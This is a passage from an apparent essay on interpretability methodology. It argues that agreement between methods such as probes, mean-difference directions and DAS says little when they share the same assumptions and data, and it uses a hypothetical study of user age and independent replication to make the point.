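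The researcher in the example could have compared the probe with the difference between the average activations of minors and adults, and with a direction trained by DAS. All three would probably have agreed closely, because each method produces a single direction and would have been applied to chats in which the minor was nearly always the user. For a similar reason, Joshi and colleagues treat agreement between the language models that rated claims in their pilot study as a check of consistency, not validity. Those models had probably learned from much of the same interpretability literature.

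Agreement between methods is more informative when they use different evidence. For example, Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for the position signal whether or not they trained on GPT-2 Small's answers. A flaw in the training on answers could have affected only one of the results, though both methods still assumed that the signal lies along one direction.

The same applies to independent replication. A second team that reran the age study with the original code and chats would get the same numbers and the same wrong label. A team that had only the written claim would have to collect its own chats, and could find the mistake if some of them came from parents asking about their children.
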